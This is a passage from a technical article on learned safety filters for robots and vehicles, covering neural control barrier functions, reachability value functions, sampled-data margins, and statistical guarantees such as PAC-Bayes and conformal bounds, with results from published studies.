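The usual solver stores V on a grid of states. With 100 points per variable, the grid needs 10,000 values for two variables and a trillion for six. Derajić puts the practical limit at about five or six variables. Even a small problem can take seconds or minutes to solve, and the answer is valid only for the obstacles included. A robot that discovers a new wall would have to repeat the calculation, so researchers train networks in advance to approximate V, or some smaller valid barrier, in many environments.

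### Training at sampled states

If computed values of V are available, a network can learn to copy them. Otherwise, training can penalise violations of the properties a barrier must have. For each sampled state x, the loss adds

- max(0, ε + h(x)) if x is dangerous, which pushes h below zero there
- max(0, ε − h(x)) if x is known to be safe, which pushes h above zero
- the amount by which the best allowed command fails the barrier condition.

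Here ε is a small positive margin. Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2022) trained on 10,000 samples with a loss of this kind in *Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates*. Their last term was the objective value of the controller's optimisation problem, with its constraints relaxed.

The safety theorem requires the barrier condition to hold at every state in the protected region, but a low loss shows only that the network behaves well at the sampled states. In *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation*, Harms, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) measured how often trained networks failed for a quadrotor limited to 2 m/s² of acceleration. They trained a barrier together with a controller, which they used only to show that a suitable command existed, and tested both on 1,000 new laser scans with 256 random states each. The barrier was wrongly positive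 at 0.084% of dangerous states, the controller exceeded the acceleration limit in 0.321% of samples, and its command failed the barrier condition in 1.133%.

The last figure may overstate the problem, since another command might have satisfied the condition. But the filter runs 20 times a second, so if failures were independent, a ten-second flight would have a 90% chance of at least one. Neighbouring states resemble each other, though, so failures are not independent, and a brief one need not cause a crash. In simulated flights among pillars, where a constant forward command would have crashed the robot every time without the filter, the filter avoided collisions in 97.0% to 99.7% of runs without sensor noise or delay. With both noise and delay, it avoided them in 95.0% to 98.3%.

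More testing can narrow the gap. Dawson and colleagues checked 100,000 random states and found an acceptable command at every one. If the robot meets states in the same proportions as the sampling did, the share of failing states is below about 0.003% with 95% confidence. That condition may not hold for a controller that heads straight for obstacles. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that the check "falls short of a formal proof".

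Formal verification must also cover the states between the samples. One way is to place samples so densely that no violation can occur between them, as in the proof by Wu and Drgoňa. Another is to give the network and the equations of motion to a solver that searches a whole region for a violation. The solver either finds one, which can be added to the training data, or proves that none exists.

Both become much harder when the barrier has to work in many environments. The quadrotor has four state variables, so a grid with ten values of each has 10,000 points. Its barrier also takes 32 laser distances as input, and a grid with ten values of each of these 36 variables would have 10³⁶ points. A proof would apply only to the equations of motion and the input range that the verifier covered.

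The structure of the network can guarantee one property without any search. Derajić computes the distance ℓ directly from the observed obstacles and trains the network to supply only a correction r:

h = ℓ − r, where the output layer forces r to be positive.

Since h never exceeds ℓ, no training error can make h positive inside an observed obstacle. For the car, the ideal correction is the braking distance v²/(2b). If the network underestimates this distance, the car can still brake too late, so the barrier condition remains unproved.

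### Barriers that take sensor readings as input

A barrier that depends only on the robot's state stores obstacle positions in its weights, so it becomes wrong when an obstacle moves. Dawson and colleagues therefore trained a barrier that takes the current laser scan as input. With the sign convention used here, the barrier is the distance to the nearest scanned point, minus the required clearance, minus a learned correction. A small network computes the correction by processing each scanned point separately and keeping the largest value of each feature across the points, so their order does not matter.

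The scan-based barrier was trained in an environment with eight randomly placed obstacles and tested on a simulated car in 500 new random environments. The car never collided, and it reached the goal within ten seconds in 93.2% of runs. A similar barrier that took only the robot's state as input led to more collisions. Model predictive control came close to the scan-based barrier, avoiding collisions in 99.6% of runs and reaching the goal in 90.4%, but it took 102 ms per decision instead of 18 ms. The small difference in safety between these two could be chance, so the scan-based barrier's clearest advantages are that it collided less often than the state-based barrier and computed decisions faster than model predictive control.

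Making h depend on a scan complicates the barrier condition, because the filter must account for how the scan will change as the robot moves. Dawson and colleagues predict the next scan by shifting and rotating the current one. This works for visible surfaces but not for anything hidden behind them. Harms and colleagues, and also Derajić, instead keep the last scan fixed until a new one arrives. If the obstacles are stationary, the old scan still describes them correctly, so the filter only has to track the robot's motion relative to where it took the scan.

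When a new scan replaces the old one, a newly visible obstacle can leave the robot outside the new protected region, even though it was inside the previous one. Harms and colleagues therefore switch to the new scan only if the robot is inside the new region, and otherwise keep using the old one. They prove that this keeps the robot safe if the barrier is valid for every possible scan, but their own violation rates show that this assumption is only approximately true.

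Derajić derives a requirement on the sensor's range. Suppose the range is ρ, the robot's top speed is v_max, scans arrive every Δt seconds, and new obstacles appear only at the edge of the sensor's view. A new obstacle is then at least ρ − v_maxΔt away when it is first detected. This distance must exceed β, the farthest that the region of unavoidable collision can extend beyond an obstacle. For the car on the slippery road, β is about the stopping distance. With ten scans a second, the sensor needs a range of 6.75 m for a top speed of 5 m/s and 26 m for 10 m/s. The condition does not cover an obstacle that comes into view from behind a nearby corner. Also, a robot that can avoid each new obstacle on its own may not be able to avoid all of them together.

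### Weights generated from the scene

A filter needs the value and gradient of h at every control step, and the systems Derajić tested run at least ten control steps for every scan. Processing the whole scan at every step would repeat the same work. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, avoids this by processing each scan only once. It generates a small network that computes h from the robot's state alone, and the filter uses that network until the next scan arrives.

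Derajić collected local obstacle maps in simulation and used a grid solver to compute the value function for each. The two networks then learned to reproduce these solutions, with extra weight on errors near V = 0, where a small mistake changes which states count as safe. The robot stays close to the centre of the map between scans, so the networks only have to learn V in a small central patch, but at every speed and heading.

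A related method for moving obstacles learns a barrier for the robot and a single obstacle, using their relative position and motion. It applies the same barrier to every obstacle in view and combines the results, so the number of obstacles can change without retraining. In simulations and in tests with ground and flying robots, the reachability-based methods avoided collisions better than methods based on distance or hand-designed barriers. The advantage was particularly clear among moving obstacles and for controllers that planned only a short way ahead.

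The grid solver still limits these methods to machines with few state variables. Derajić later replaces the solver with a search over sequences of extreme commands, such as full braking and full throttle. Extreme commands are enough because, as in the corner test of Zeng and colleagues, one of them always gives the largest V̇. A graphics processor can run many of these searches at once, and Derajić used the resulting values to train barriers for systems with up to 13 state variables. The values are approximate because each search covers a limited time and a limited number of command changes.

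### Track shape and grip

A laser scan shows where the obstacles are but not how slippery the road is. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) use one network to approximate the value function of a car with eight state variables. The network's inputs include the track boundaries up to 254 m ahead, the road's friction coefficient, and the strength of the disturbances to guard against. The safety requirement is that the car's centre of gravity stays between the boundaries.

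At each control step, the filter predicts the outcome of 129 candidate commands and discards those that would make V fall too fast. It applies the remaining command closest to the nominal one. If none remains, a learned recovery controller takes over. The filter never differentiates V, so it works even where V has kinks.

Sahin and colleagues trained one network on 27 racing circuits and tested it in simulation on 11 tracks with different shapes. The nominal controller was deliberately too aggressive, and without a filter it always left the track. The table shows the results when the filter received the correct friction coefficient, with 30 runs at each friction level.

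| Friction coefficient | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs leaving the track, network trained only at 0.92 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 43% | 53% | 53% |
| Runs leaving the track, network given the friction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean speed, network given the friction (m/s) | 5.3 | 8.9 | 13.1 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Mean speed, network trained for each test track (m/s) | 5.3 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 16.9 | 19.0 |

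The network performed almost as well as if it had trained on the test tracks. It was up to 0.45 m/s slower than networks trained for a single friction level, so handling a range of friction levels reduced its performance more than handling new track shapes did. Only the track shapes were new, because training had covered friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0, so these tests don't show how the network would perform on ice. Thirty runs without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10% at any one friction level.

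The results also depend on an accurate estimate of grip. When the true coefficient was 0.92, the car stayed on the track if the coefficient used by the filter was within about 0.1 of it. With an error of 0.2, the car left the track in 40% of runs if the value was too low and 43% if it was too high. An error of 0.3 raised this to about 90% in either direction. If the filter overestimates grip, it intervenes too late. Underestimating grip isn't reliably safer, because the resulting commands can also take a car with more grip than expected off the track. On a slippery surface with a true coefficient of 0.72, overestimation was worse. The car failed in 73% of runs when the filter used 0.92, compared with 17% when it used 0.52.

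A filter can allow for small errors by taking the lowest V over a range of friction values. With a range of 10% either side, this version also kept every run on the track when the range was centred on the true friction. It was 0.7 m/s slower at a friction coefficient of 0.6 but only 0.1 m/s slower at 1.2.

The team then installed the filter in a full-size electric car and asked a professional driver to try to leave the track. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time, often reversing the steering near the edge, and the car stayed within the boundaries in every session. The car reached 20.8 m/s and accelerations of about 1 g. It also stayed on the track when the team set the filter's friction coefficient to values between 0.80 and 1.00 on a surface measured at 0.92. The team did not test 0.72 or 1.12, the nearest values that had caused failures in simulation.

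With an automatic racing controller, the network that had never trained on the test tracks was as fast as the one that had. It averaged 18.08 seconds per lap on an oval, compared with 18.43 for the other network, and 22.30 seconds on a bean-shaped track, compared with 22.38. Both tracks were dry pavement, and the car located itself by precise satellite positioning. On an unfamiliar road, a car would have to estimate both the boundaries and the grip. Sahin and colleagues treat the learned value function as uncertified. The safety requirement also does not cover the car's corners or a rollover.

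### One filter for several robots

The robot's body can be new as well as its surroundings. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one safety value function for several two-armed robots. The same hand movement can be safe for one robot and make another hit something with its elbow, so the network needs information about the shape of the arms. It represents each moving link by a list of features, including position, orientation and velocity, and can process any number of links. A pretrained robot model, HoloBrain-0, supplies other features of the arms and the scene.

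If the network predicts that the nominal command would lead to a collision, this filter replaces that command completely with one from a learned safety controller. The filter does not solve a quadratic program.

The tests used five simulated robots and five tasks, such as stacking bowls, with an obstacle in the arms' path. Tabbara and colleagues trained five versions of the filter, leaving out a different robot each time. The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision.

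| Robot | No filter | Filter trained with this robot | Filter trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Average | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |

The filter clearly transferred to some of the robots, but half of all runs with an unfamiliar robot still ended in a collision. The improvement was small on the Franka-Panda, which has seven joints per arm, one more than the training robots. Collisions became slightly more frequent on the Piper. Each figure in the last column comes from 250 runs, so both changes could be due to chance. The filter also reduced the task completion rate, from 32.2% to 29.4% for unfamiliar robots and to 23.7% for familiar ones.

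Filters trained on four robots had an average collision rate of 49.8% on unfamiliar robots, compared with 54.4% for filters trained on one. But results varied by about eight percentage points between filters of the same kind, so this is weak evidence that more variety helps. HoloBrain-0's training data may also have included these robots, in which case they were not truly unfamiliar. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter has no formal guarantee.

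### Barriers learned from recorded data

All these methods train with a simulator or a model of the machine. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a barrier from existing recordings, each consisting of a state, the command that followed and the next state. It makes two changes to the reachability update, V(x) ← min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(next state)}.

The update by itself accepts useless answers. If V equals the same very low number everywhere, for example, the update leaves it unchanged. They therefore train the network towards

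(1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), V(next state)},

with γ slightly below 1, so that the current margin always has some influence.

The target also omits the maximum over commands, because the recordings contain only the commands that somebody tried. Fitting the average outcome would make V reflect the recorded driver's habits, including the bad ones, so the method penalises underestimates more than overestimates. With a setting of 0.9, for example, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size. This moves V towards the best outcomes in the data without requiring the network to predict the results of untried commands. However, V can be too high when a good outcome came from luck rather than a good command.

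In a simulated task, a car had to avoid a stationary obstacle. A controller that imitated the recordings was safe in 48.9% of runs, and adding the learned barrier raised this to 98.3%. The best of three earlier barrier methods for recorded data reached 93.6% with the same controller. But the barrier takes only the car's state as input, so it would be wrong if the obstacle moved, as Dawson and colleagues found with their state-based barrier.

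The quadratic program still needs equations of motion, which Tayal and colleagues learn from the same recordings. Replacing the learned equations with the true ones raised the share of safe runs only slightly, to 99.5%. Using the learned equations to train the barrier as well lowered the share to 94.6%, probably because training then relied on predictions for commands that the recordings did not contain. Tayal and colleagues prove that the method keeps the machine safe over one step if the barrier and the equations are exact. Both are approximations in practice, and the researchers say that the learned barrier is "not a formally verified certificate".

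## What the guarantee covers in a new environment

A claim that a controller generalises safely can mean that it is safe in every environment that meets certain assumptions, that it fails in at most a certain share of environments drawn from some distribution, or that it did well on average in tests. The theorem behind the alpha-net supports the first meaning. The losses that Ma and colleagues report for new obstacles measure only average performance, which is weak evidence about safety.

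### The guarantee as an argument

For a known barrier function with learned decay rates, the argument has six premises, along with the usual smoothness conditions:

1. The equation of motion is exact.
2. The function h is positive only where the safety requirement holds, and the filter uses its correct value and gradient.
3. At the start, h and every other function in the chain before the last are at least zero.
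4. The decay rates are positive and bounded, and the constraint accounts for any change in them.
5. At every moment, some command within the actuator limits satisfies all the constraints, and the machine carries out the command that the filter picks.
6. The constraints hold continuously, including between control updates.

If all six premises hold, the machine never leaves the safe set, and this guarantee is deterministic. If any premise fails, the machine may still be safe, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect it.

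| Premise | Can learning break it? | Can a new environment break it? | Check during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact motion | Only if a network supplies the model | Yes, through ice, wind or a heavier load | Compare predicted and measured motion |
| Correct h | Only if a network supplies h or its inputs | Yes, through an obstacle that moves or that the sensors miss | Compare h with new sensor readings |
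| Valid start | Yes, if the learned rates are too low for the starting state | Yes, if the machine starts faster or closer to an obstacle | Evaluate the chain at the starting state |
| Admissible rates | Yes, unless the controller limits the rates and allows for changes in them | Yes, if unfamiliar inputs make the rates jump | Check the rates at every update |
| Feasibility | Yes, through rates that demand too much braking or conflict with each other | Yes, through weaker brakes or additional obstacles | Look for a solution, though this covers only the current instant |
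| Enforcement between updates | Yes, through very high rates or training that favours the edge of the safe set | Yes, through higher speeds or slower computation | Time the updates and include a margin |

A network that sets only the decay rates cannot make the first two premises false, but a new environment easily can. These premises are also the hardest to check. The controller can check the starting state and the rates by calculation, but comparing predicted and measured motion reveals a slippery road only after the tyres have begun to slip, and sensors cannot detect an obstacle that is out of view.

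### Errors in the model

A car approaching a wall at 5 m/s with both rates at 1 per second starts braking 10 m away. Suppose its brakes deliver only half the deceleration that the filter commands. Because the car slows too little, the filter's command peaks at 3.2 m/s² instead of 1.8, but the distance now follows 10e^(−t/2)cos(t/2), and the car hits the wall after 3.1 seconds at 1.0 m/s. With brakes that deliver 80%, it still hits the wall, at 6 cm/s. The filter satisfies its constraint throughout because it evaluates the constraint with a model that wrongly assumes full braking.

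A robust margin prevents this if the designer knows how large the error can be. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, write the true motion as the model's prediction plus an error ε, whose length never exceeds r. The filter then enforces

∇h · (f + gu) + ph ≥ ‖∇h‖r,

where f and g come from the model. The true rate of change of h differs from the predicted one by ∇h · ε, which is at worst −‖∇h‖r. Any command that satisfies the robust condition therefore satisfies the ordinary condition for the true motion. The error bound need only hold along the path that the machine actually takes.

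A robot that controls its velocity and approaches a wall with p = 1 per second needs a margin of 0.2 m/s if wind can push it at up to 0.2 m/s. In the worst case, when the wind blows toward the wall at full strength, the robot keeps getting closer to the wall without reaching it. In still air it stops 0.2 m short, and when the wind blows away from the wall at full strength, it stops 0.4 m short.

A fixed bound on the error at each instant allows a disturbance to persist at full strength forever. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) instead limits the total disturbance over a run. It chooses a fallback controller and defines J(x) as the least total disturbance that could cause a failure from state x while the fallback is running. The filter follows the nominal controller while J exceeds a budget D and otherwise switches to the fallback. To cause a failure, a disturbance would have to push J down to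 D and then add at least D more while the fallback is running. The machine is therefore safe against any disturbance whose total stays below D.

If the robot's fallback is to stand still, for example, J is its distance from the wall, because the wind has to push it that far to cause a collision. With a budget of 0.5 m, a 1 m/s gust lasting 0.3 seconds is harmless, although it far exceeds the earlier limit of 0.2 m/s. But the budget covers the whole run, so a steady light wind eventually exhausts it. The proof also requires the exact J, but So and colleagues approximate J by reinforcement learning and test the approximation only in experiments.

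### Between control updates

A vehicle at 5 m/s that updates its command ten times a second travels 0.5 m between updates. The filter checks its constraint only at the start of each interval, and the vehicle then holds the command while the state changes.

A filter that is safe in continuous time can fail when the robot holds each command for a fixed interval. Suppose a robot controls its velocity and is a distance d from a wall. It approaches at the fastest speed the filter allows, pd, where p is the decay rate. If it holds that speed for T seconds, the remaining distance is d(1 − pT). With T = 0.1 seconds and p = 3 per second, the robot covers 30% of the remaining distance in each interval and never reaches the wall. With p above 10 per second, it hits the wall within one interval. The update rate therefore sets an upper limit on the decay rate. The continuous-time theorem doesn't include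 this limit, and a network may exceed it.

*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) compares margins that restore the guarantee. One approach keeps the ordinary barrier condition true throughout each sampling interval of length T. If the state moves at a rate of at most Δ, and the terms of the condition change by at most L per unit of movement, a margin of LTΔ is enough.

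A less cautious approach only prevents h from crossing zero before the next update. With η as a bound on how quickly ḣ can fall while the command stays constant, the filter requires

ḣ ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½Tη, with γ between 0 and 1.

At a time τ into the interval, h is at least h₀ + τḣ₀ − ½τ²η, where h₀ and ḣ₀ are the values of h and its time derivative at the last update. Substituting the condition shows that h is at least (1 − γτ/T)h₀ + ½ητ(T − τ), and neither term can be negative.

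Each margin excludes a band along the edge of the safe set. The band's width shrinks in proportion to T, the time between updates, for the first margin and in proportion to T² for the second. Breeden and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle with a radius of 10 units. With updates every 0.1 seconds, the first band was at least 0.54 units wide and the second 0.013. Updating ten times as often made the first band ten times narrower and the second a hundred times narrower. Only the controllers that used the second margin got through a corridor 0.3 units wide.

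*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) removes the derivative from the condition. The new condition uses the equation of motion to predict h at the next update, limits how far h may fall by then, and adds a small buffer for the time between updates.

BarrierNet has no such margin, and its traffic-merging test shows how training can make that a problem. Vehicles from two roads merge into one lane, and each must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front. Xiao and colleagues trained ten networks to imitate an optimal controller that balances travel time against energy use and takes 30 seconds to compute a solution. After about 6 seconds, the controller's trajectories lie exactly on the 1.8-second limit. BarrierNet learned to follow at that limit too, and its time gap sometimes fell slightly below it. The violations stayed small because the barrier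 condition requires h to rise when it is negative.

They then trained ten networks on data from a less efficient controller that keeps away from the limit. None of these BarrierNets violated the limit, while networks without the barrier layer sometimes did in both versions of the test. Xiao and colleagues therefore advise against using training data from the edge of the safe set. However, a loss that rewards speed or low energy use tends to push a machine towards that edge, so training for better average performance can make the lack of a safety margin a bigger problem.

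The second margin of Breeden and colleagues suggests that a small buffer would have been enough in the merging test, where h is the gap to the vehicle in front minus 1.8 times the controlled vehicle's speed. If the two vehicles' accelerations differ by at most 5 m/s², updates at 10 Hz require a buffer of ½ × 0.1² × 5 m, or 2.5 cm. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that even a filter without a margin keeps the state within a slightly enlarged safe set if the error from holding commands is small enough.

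### What a clean test record supports

When nobody can verify the guarantee's premises, as with most learned barriers, repeated tests can still give an upper bound on the controller's failure rate. If the true failure rate is q, the chance that 200 independent runs all succeed is (1 − q)^200, which is just under 5% at q = 1.5%. So 200 runs without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1.5%. For n such runs the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 runs without a failure.

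*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives a version that allows for failures. After k failures in N runs, a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution gives the confidence limits for the probability of a safe run. With no failures in 200 runs, the upper limit on the probability of failure is again 1.5%. With one failure, it is about 2.4%.

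The calculation counts independent runs, not steps, because successive states within a run resemble each other. Two hundred runs of 1,000 steps therefore give 200 observations. Runs in one building support a claim only about that building, because a claim about buildings in general requires a random sample of buildings. The limit applies to the failure rate per run, so a controller that fails in 1.5% of runs has a 78% chance of failing at least once in the next hundred.

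### PAC-Bayes control

The simple calculation requires fresh environments, because training may have fitted the controller to the old ones. PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that bounds how well a learned rule will do on new data, can use the training environments themselves. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applied this theory to robots. The paper assumes that training and test environments come independently from the same unknown distribution, and that a simulator can calculate a cost between 0 and 1 for any controller in each training environment, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

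Before using the training environments, the designer chooses a probability distribution P₀ over controllers. Training replaces it with a distribution P, from which the robot draws its controller. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training environments,

expected cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)) / (2N)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖P₀), measures how far training has moved P from P₀. Tuning a controller extensively to fit the training environments makes the bound's second term larger. With δ = 0.01, that term is at least 0.195 for 100 environments and 0.066 for 1,000, even if training leaves P equal to P₀. Another version of the bound is tighter when the training cost is low.

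Majumdar and colleagues applied the tighter version to a simulated robot that drives at 2.5 m/s among 20 to 40 cylinders and steers using distance readings along 20 rays. Training produced a distribution over 50 simple steering rules. The bounds in the table hold with 99% confidence.

| Training environments | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the collision rate | 17.8% | 13.5% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
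| Estimated true collision rate | 8.7% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The true rates, estimated from 100,000 further environments, were all below the bounds. For a small drone, the guaranteed success rate based on 1,000 simulated environments was 88.6%, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. The trials are consistent with the bound but don't test it closely, and the bound strictly applies only to the distribution of simulated environments.

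None of these controllers contains a barrier function, but the theorem requires only a cost for each environment, so a designer could apply it to a network that sets decay rates. A good safety filter would also tighten the bound. If a controller never failed in 1,000 training environments and training left P equal to P₀, the tighter version would limit the failure rate to about 0.9% with 99% confidence. If the controller never failed in 1,000 environments not used in training, the limit would be about 0.5%.

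### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a limit on the next one. A team collects n errors under the same conditions as in deployment and sorts them. The limit is the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With 99 errors and α = 0.05, that is the 95th smallest. If the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, it has the same chance of taking any of the 100 ranks. It therefore falls within the limit with at least 95% probability. This probability is an average over possible sets of 99 errors. The true probability varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

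In a robust filter, the error could be the largest model error during a run, and the limit would serve as the margin r. However, changing r changes how the machine moves, which changes the errors. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which setting r this way makes a safe system unsafe. A quantity x must stay at zero or above. In the model, a command u changes x at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so a positive command lowers x. The calibration runs all use a constant negative command and are safe. With the resulting margin, the filter requires u ≥ r − px, which is positive near x = 0, so the true system leaves the safe set. At x = 0, a command of r produces a model error of twice the margin.

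The reversed sign is an extreme case, but the weak brakes cause a similar problem. Their error grows with the braking command, so a margin calibrated on runs with gentle braking is too small for hard braking. To address this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrate in rounds. After each round they collect new runs with the current filter, and they limit the change in the margin using a calculated bound on how much that change could increase the error.

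Tabbara and colleagues address the same problem by separating calibration from certification. Their filter switches to a learned safe controller when a learned value function, minus a conformal margin for overestimates, falls to zero. The margin affects when the filter switches, so its coverage guarantee may no longer hold. They therefore fix the complete controller and test it on new runs, and the Beta distribution above applies to that test.

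Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts the margin during operation. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply it to a filter that works from camera images. At each step, a network predicts the safety value of the next action. One step later, the filter calculates how far the prediction was too high, and the margin is the (1 − α_t) quantile of all such overestimates so far. The level α_t follows

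α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each error lowers α_t by 0.04, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is an error.

The long-run share of errors therefore approaches α even if the environment changes. Starting from α₁ = 0.2, the share is within 1.7 percentage points of 20% after 1,000 steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It does not prevent several errors in a row just before a collision. The filter also checks its predictions largely against the same network's value at the next state, so if the network consistently fails to detect an obstacle, the margin may not grow.

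The table compares the adaptive filter with one that uses a fixed threshold, based on the average number of steps per run in which the learned safety value fell below the required level. This is not the same as a collision. The first four rows are for a simulated car trained with constant speed and exact steering, with 16 runs of about 600 steps. The last row is for a harder task, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

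| Test | Fixed threshold | Adaptive, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same motion as in training | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random changes in speed | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random changes in steering | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Random changes in both | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Harder task with randomly placed obstacles | 140.1 | 36.0 |

In the harder task, the adaptive filter reached about as many goals per run as the fixed one (1.20 and 1.16), but the unfiltered controller reached 5.92. With α = 0.1, the number of steps below the required level fell to 19.9, and the number of goals fell to 0.80.

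### When the distribution shifts

A guarantee proved from premises holds in any environment that meets them, whereas a statistical bound holds only for runs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose a controller succeeds in all 200 test runs, drawn from a distribution in which 2% of runs, on average, involve a narrow doorway. The statistical bound of 1.5% on its failure rate is compatible with a controller that fails in 75% of the runs with a doorway and in no others. In a building where 40% of runs involve a doorway, that controller would fail in 30% of runs, although neither it nor the doorways had changed.

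Majumdar and colleagues extend their bound to a test distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training distribution is at most a known value. In one simulation, the average obstacle radius was 0.11 m larger in testing than in training. With 5,000 training environments, the bound on the collision rate was 7.0% for the training distribution and 19.7% after allowing for the shift. The true rate after the shift was about 8%. But a designer rarely knows how far an unknown building differs from the training set. If the building contains a kind of obstacle that never occurs in the training distribution, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless.

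Ordinary conformal limits lose their guarantee when new errors are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes this problem for robots that predict other agents' movements, and uses conformal methods designed to tolerate a shift. The adaptive version keeps its long-run error rate, but its margin can grow only after it makes errors in the new environment.

### Filters that avoid unfamiliar states

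Another response to shift is to keep the machine in states that resemble its training data. In *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) learn a barrier that is positive at such states and negative elsewhere. Their data contain only safe demonstrations, recorded as camera images and commands, so they must generate negative examples. They train a model of which commands the demonstrator was likely to give, pick unlikely ones, and use a learned model of the motion to predict the state one step later. They then train the barrier to be negative at these predicted states. As with other learned barriers, training also penalises violations of the barrier condition, here by the demonstrated commands.

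The filter was tested in two simulations of 20 runs each. A robot that viewed its room from above spent 46.72% of the time touching an obstacle or outside the room without the filter, and 0.28% with it. For a car in a corridor, the filter reduced the time in collision from 81.00% to 1.56%. A simpler filter, which rejected commands that the demonstrator was unlikely to give, achieved 2.48% for the robot and 8.78% for the car at its strictest setting, and changed the commands more.

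Like other barriers trained at sampled states, this one comes without a proof, and Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge that the machine may still leave the familiar states. Both tests took place in the same room and corridor as the demonstrations, so they show that the filter can stop a poor controller from straying but don't test it in a new building. There, every state may be unfamiliar from the start, and the filter would have no familiar region to return the machine to.

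Huriot and colleagues object that treating unfamiliar states as failures can keep a robot out of places where it could safely go. Their filter lets the robot enter these states and adjusts its margin there, but the filter must learn from errors it makes along the way.
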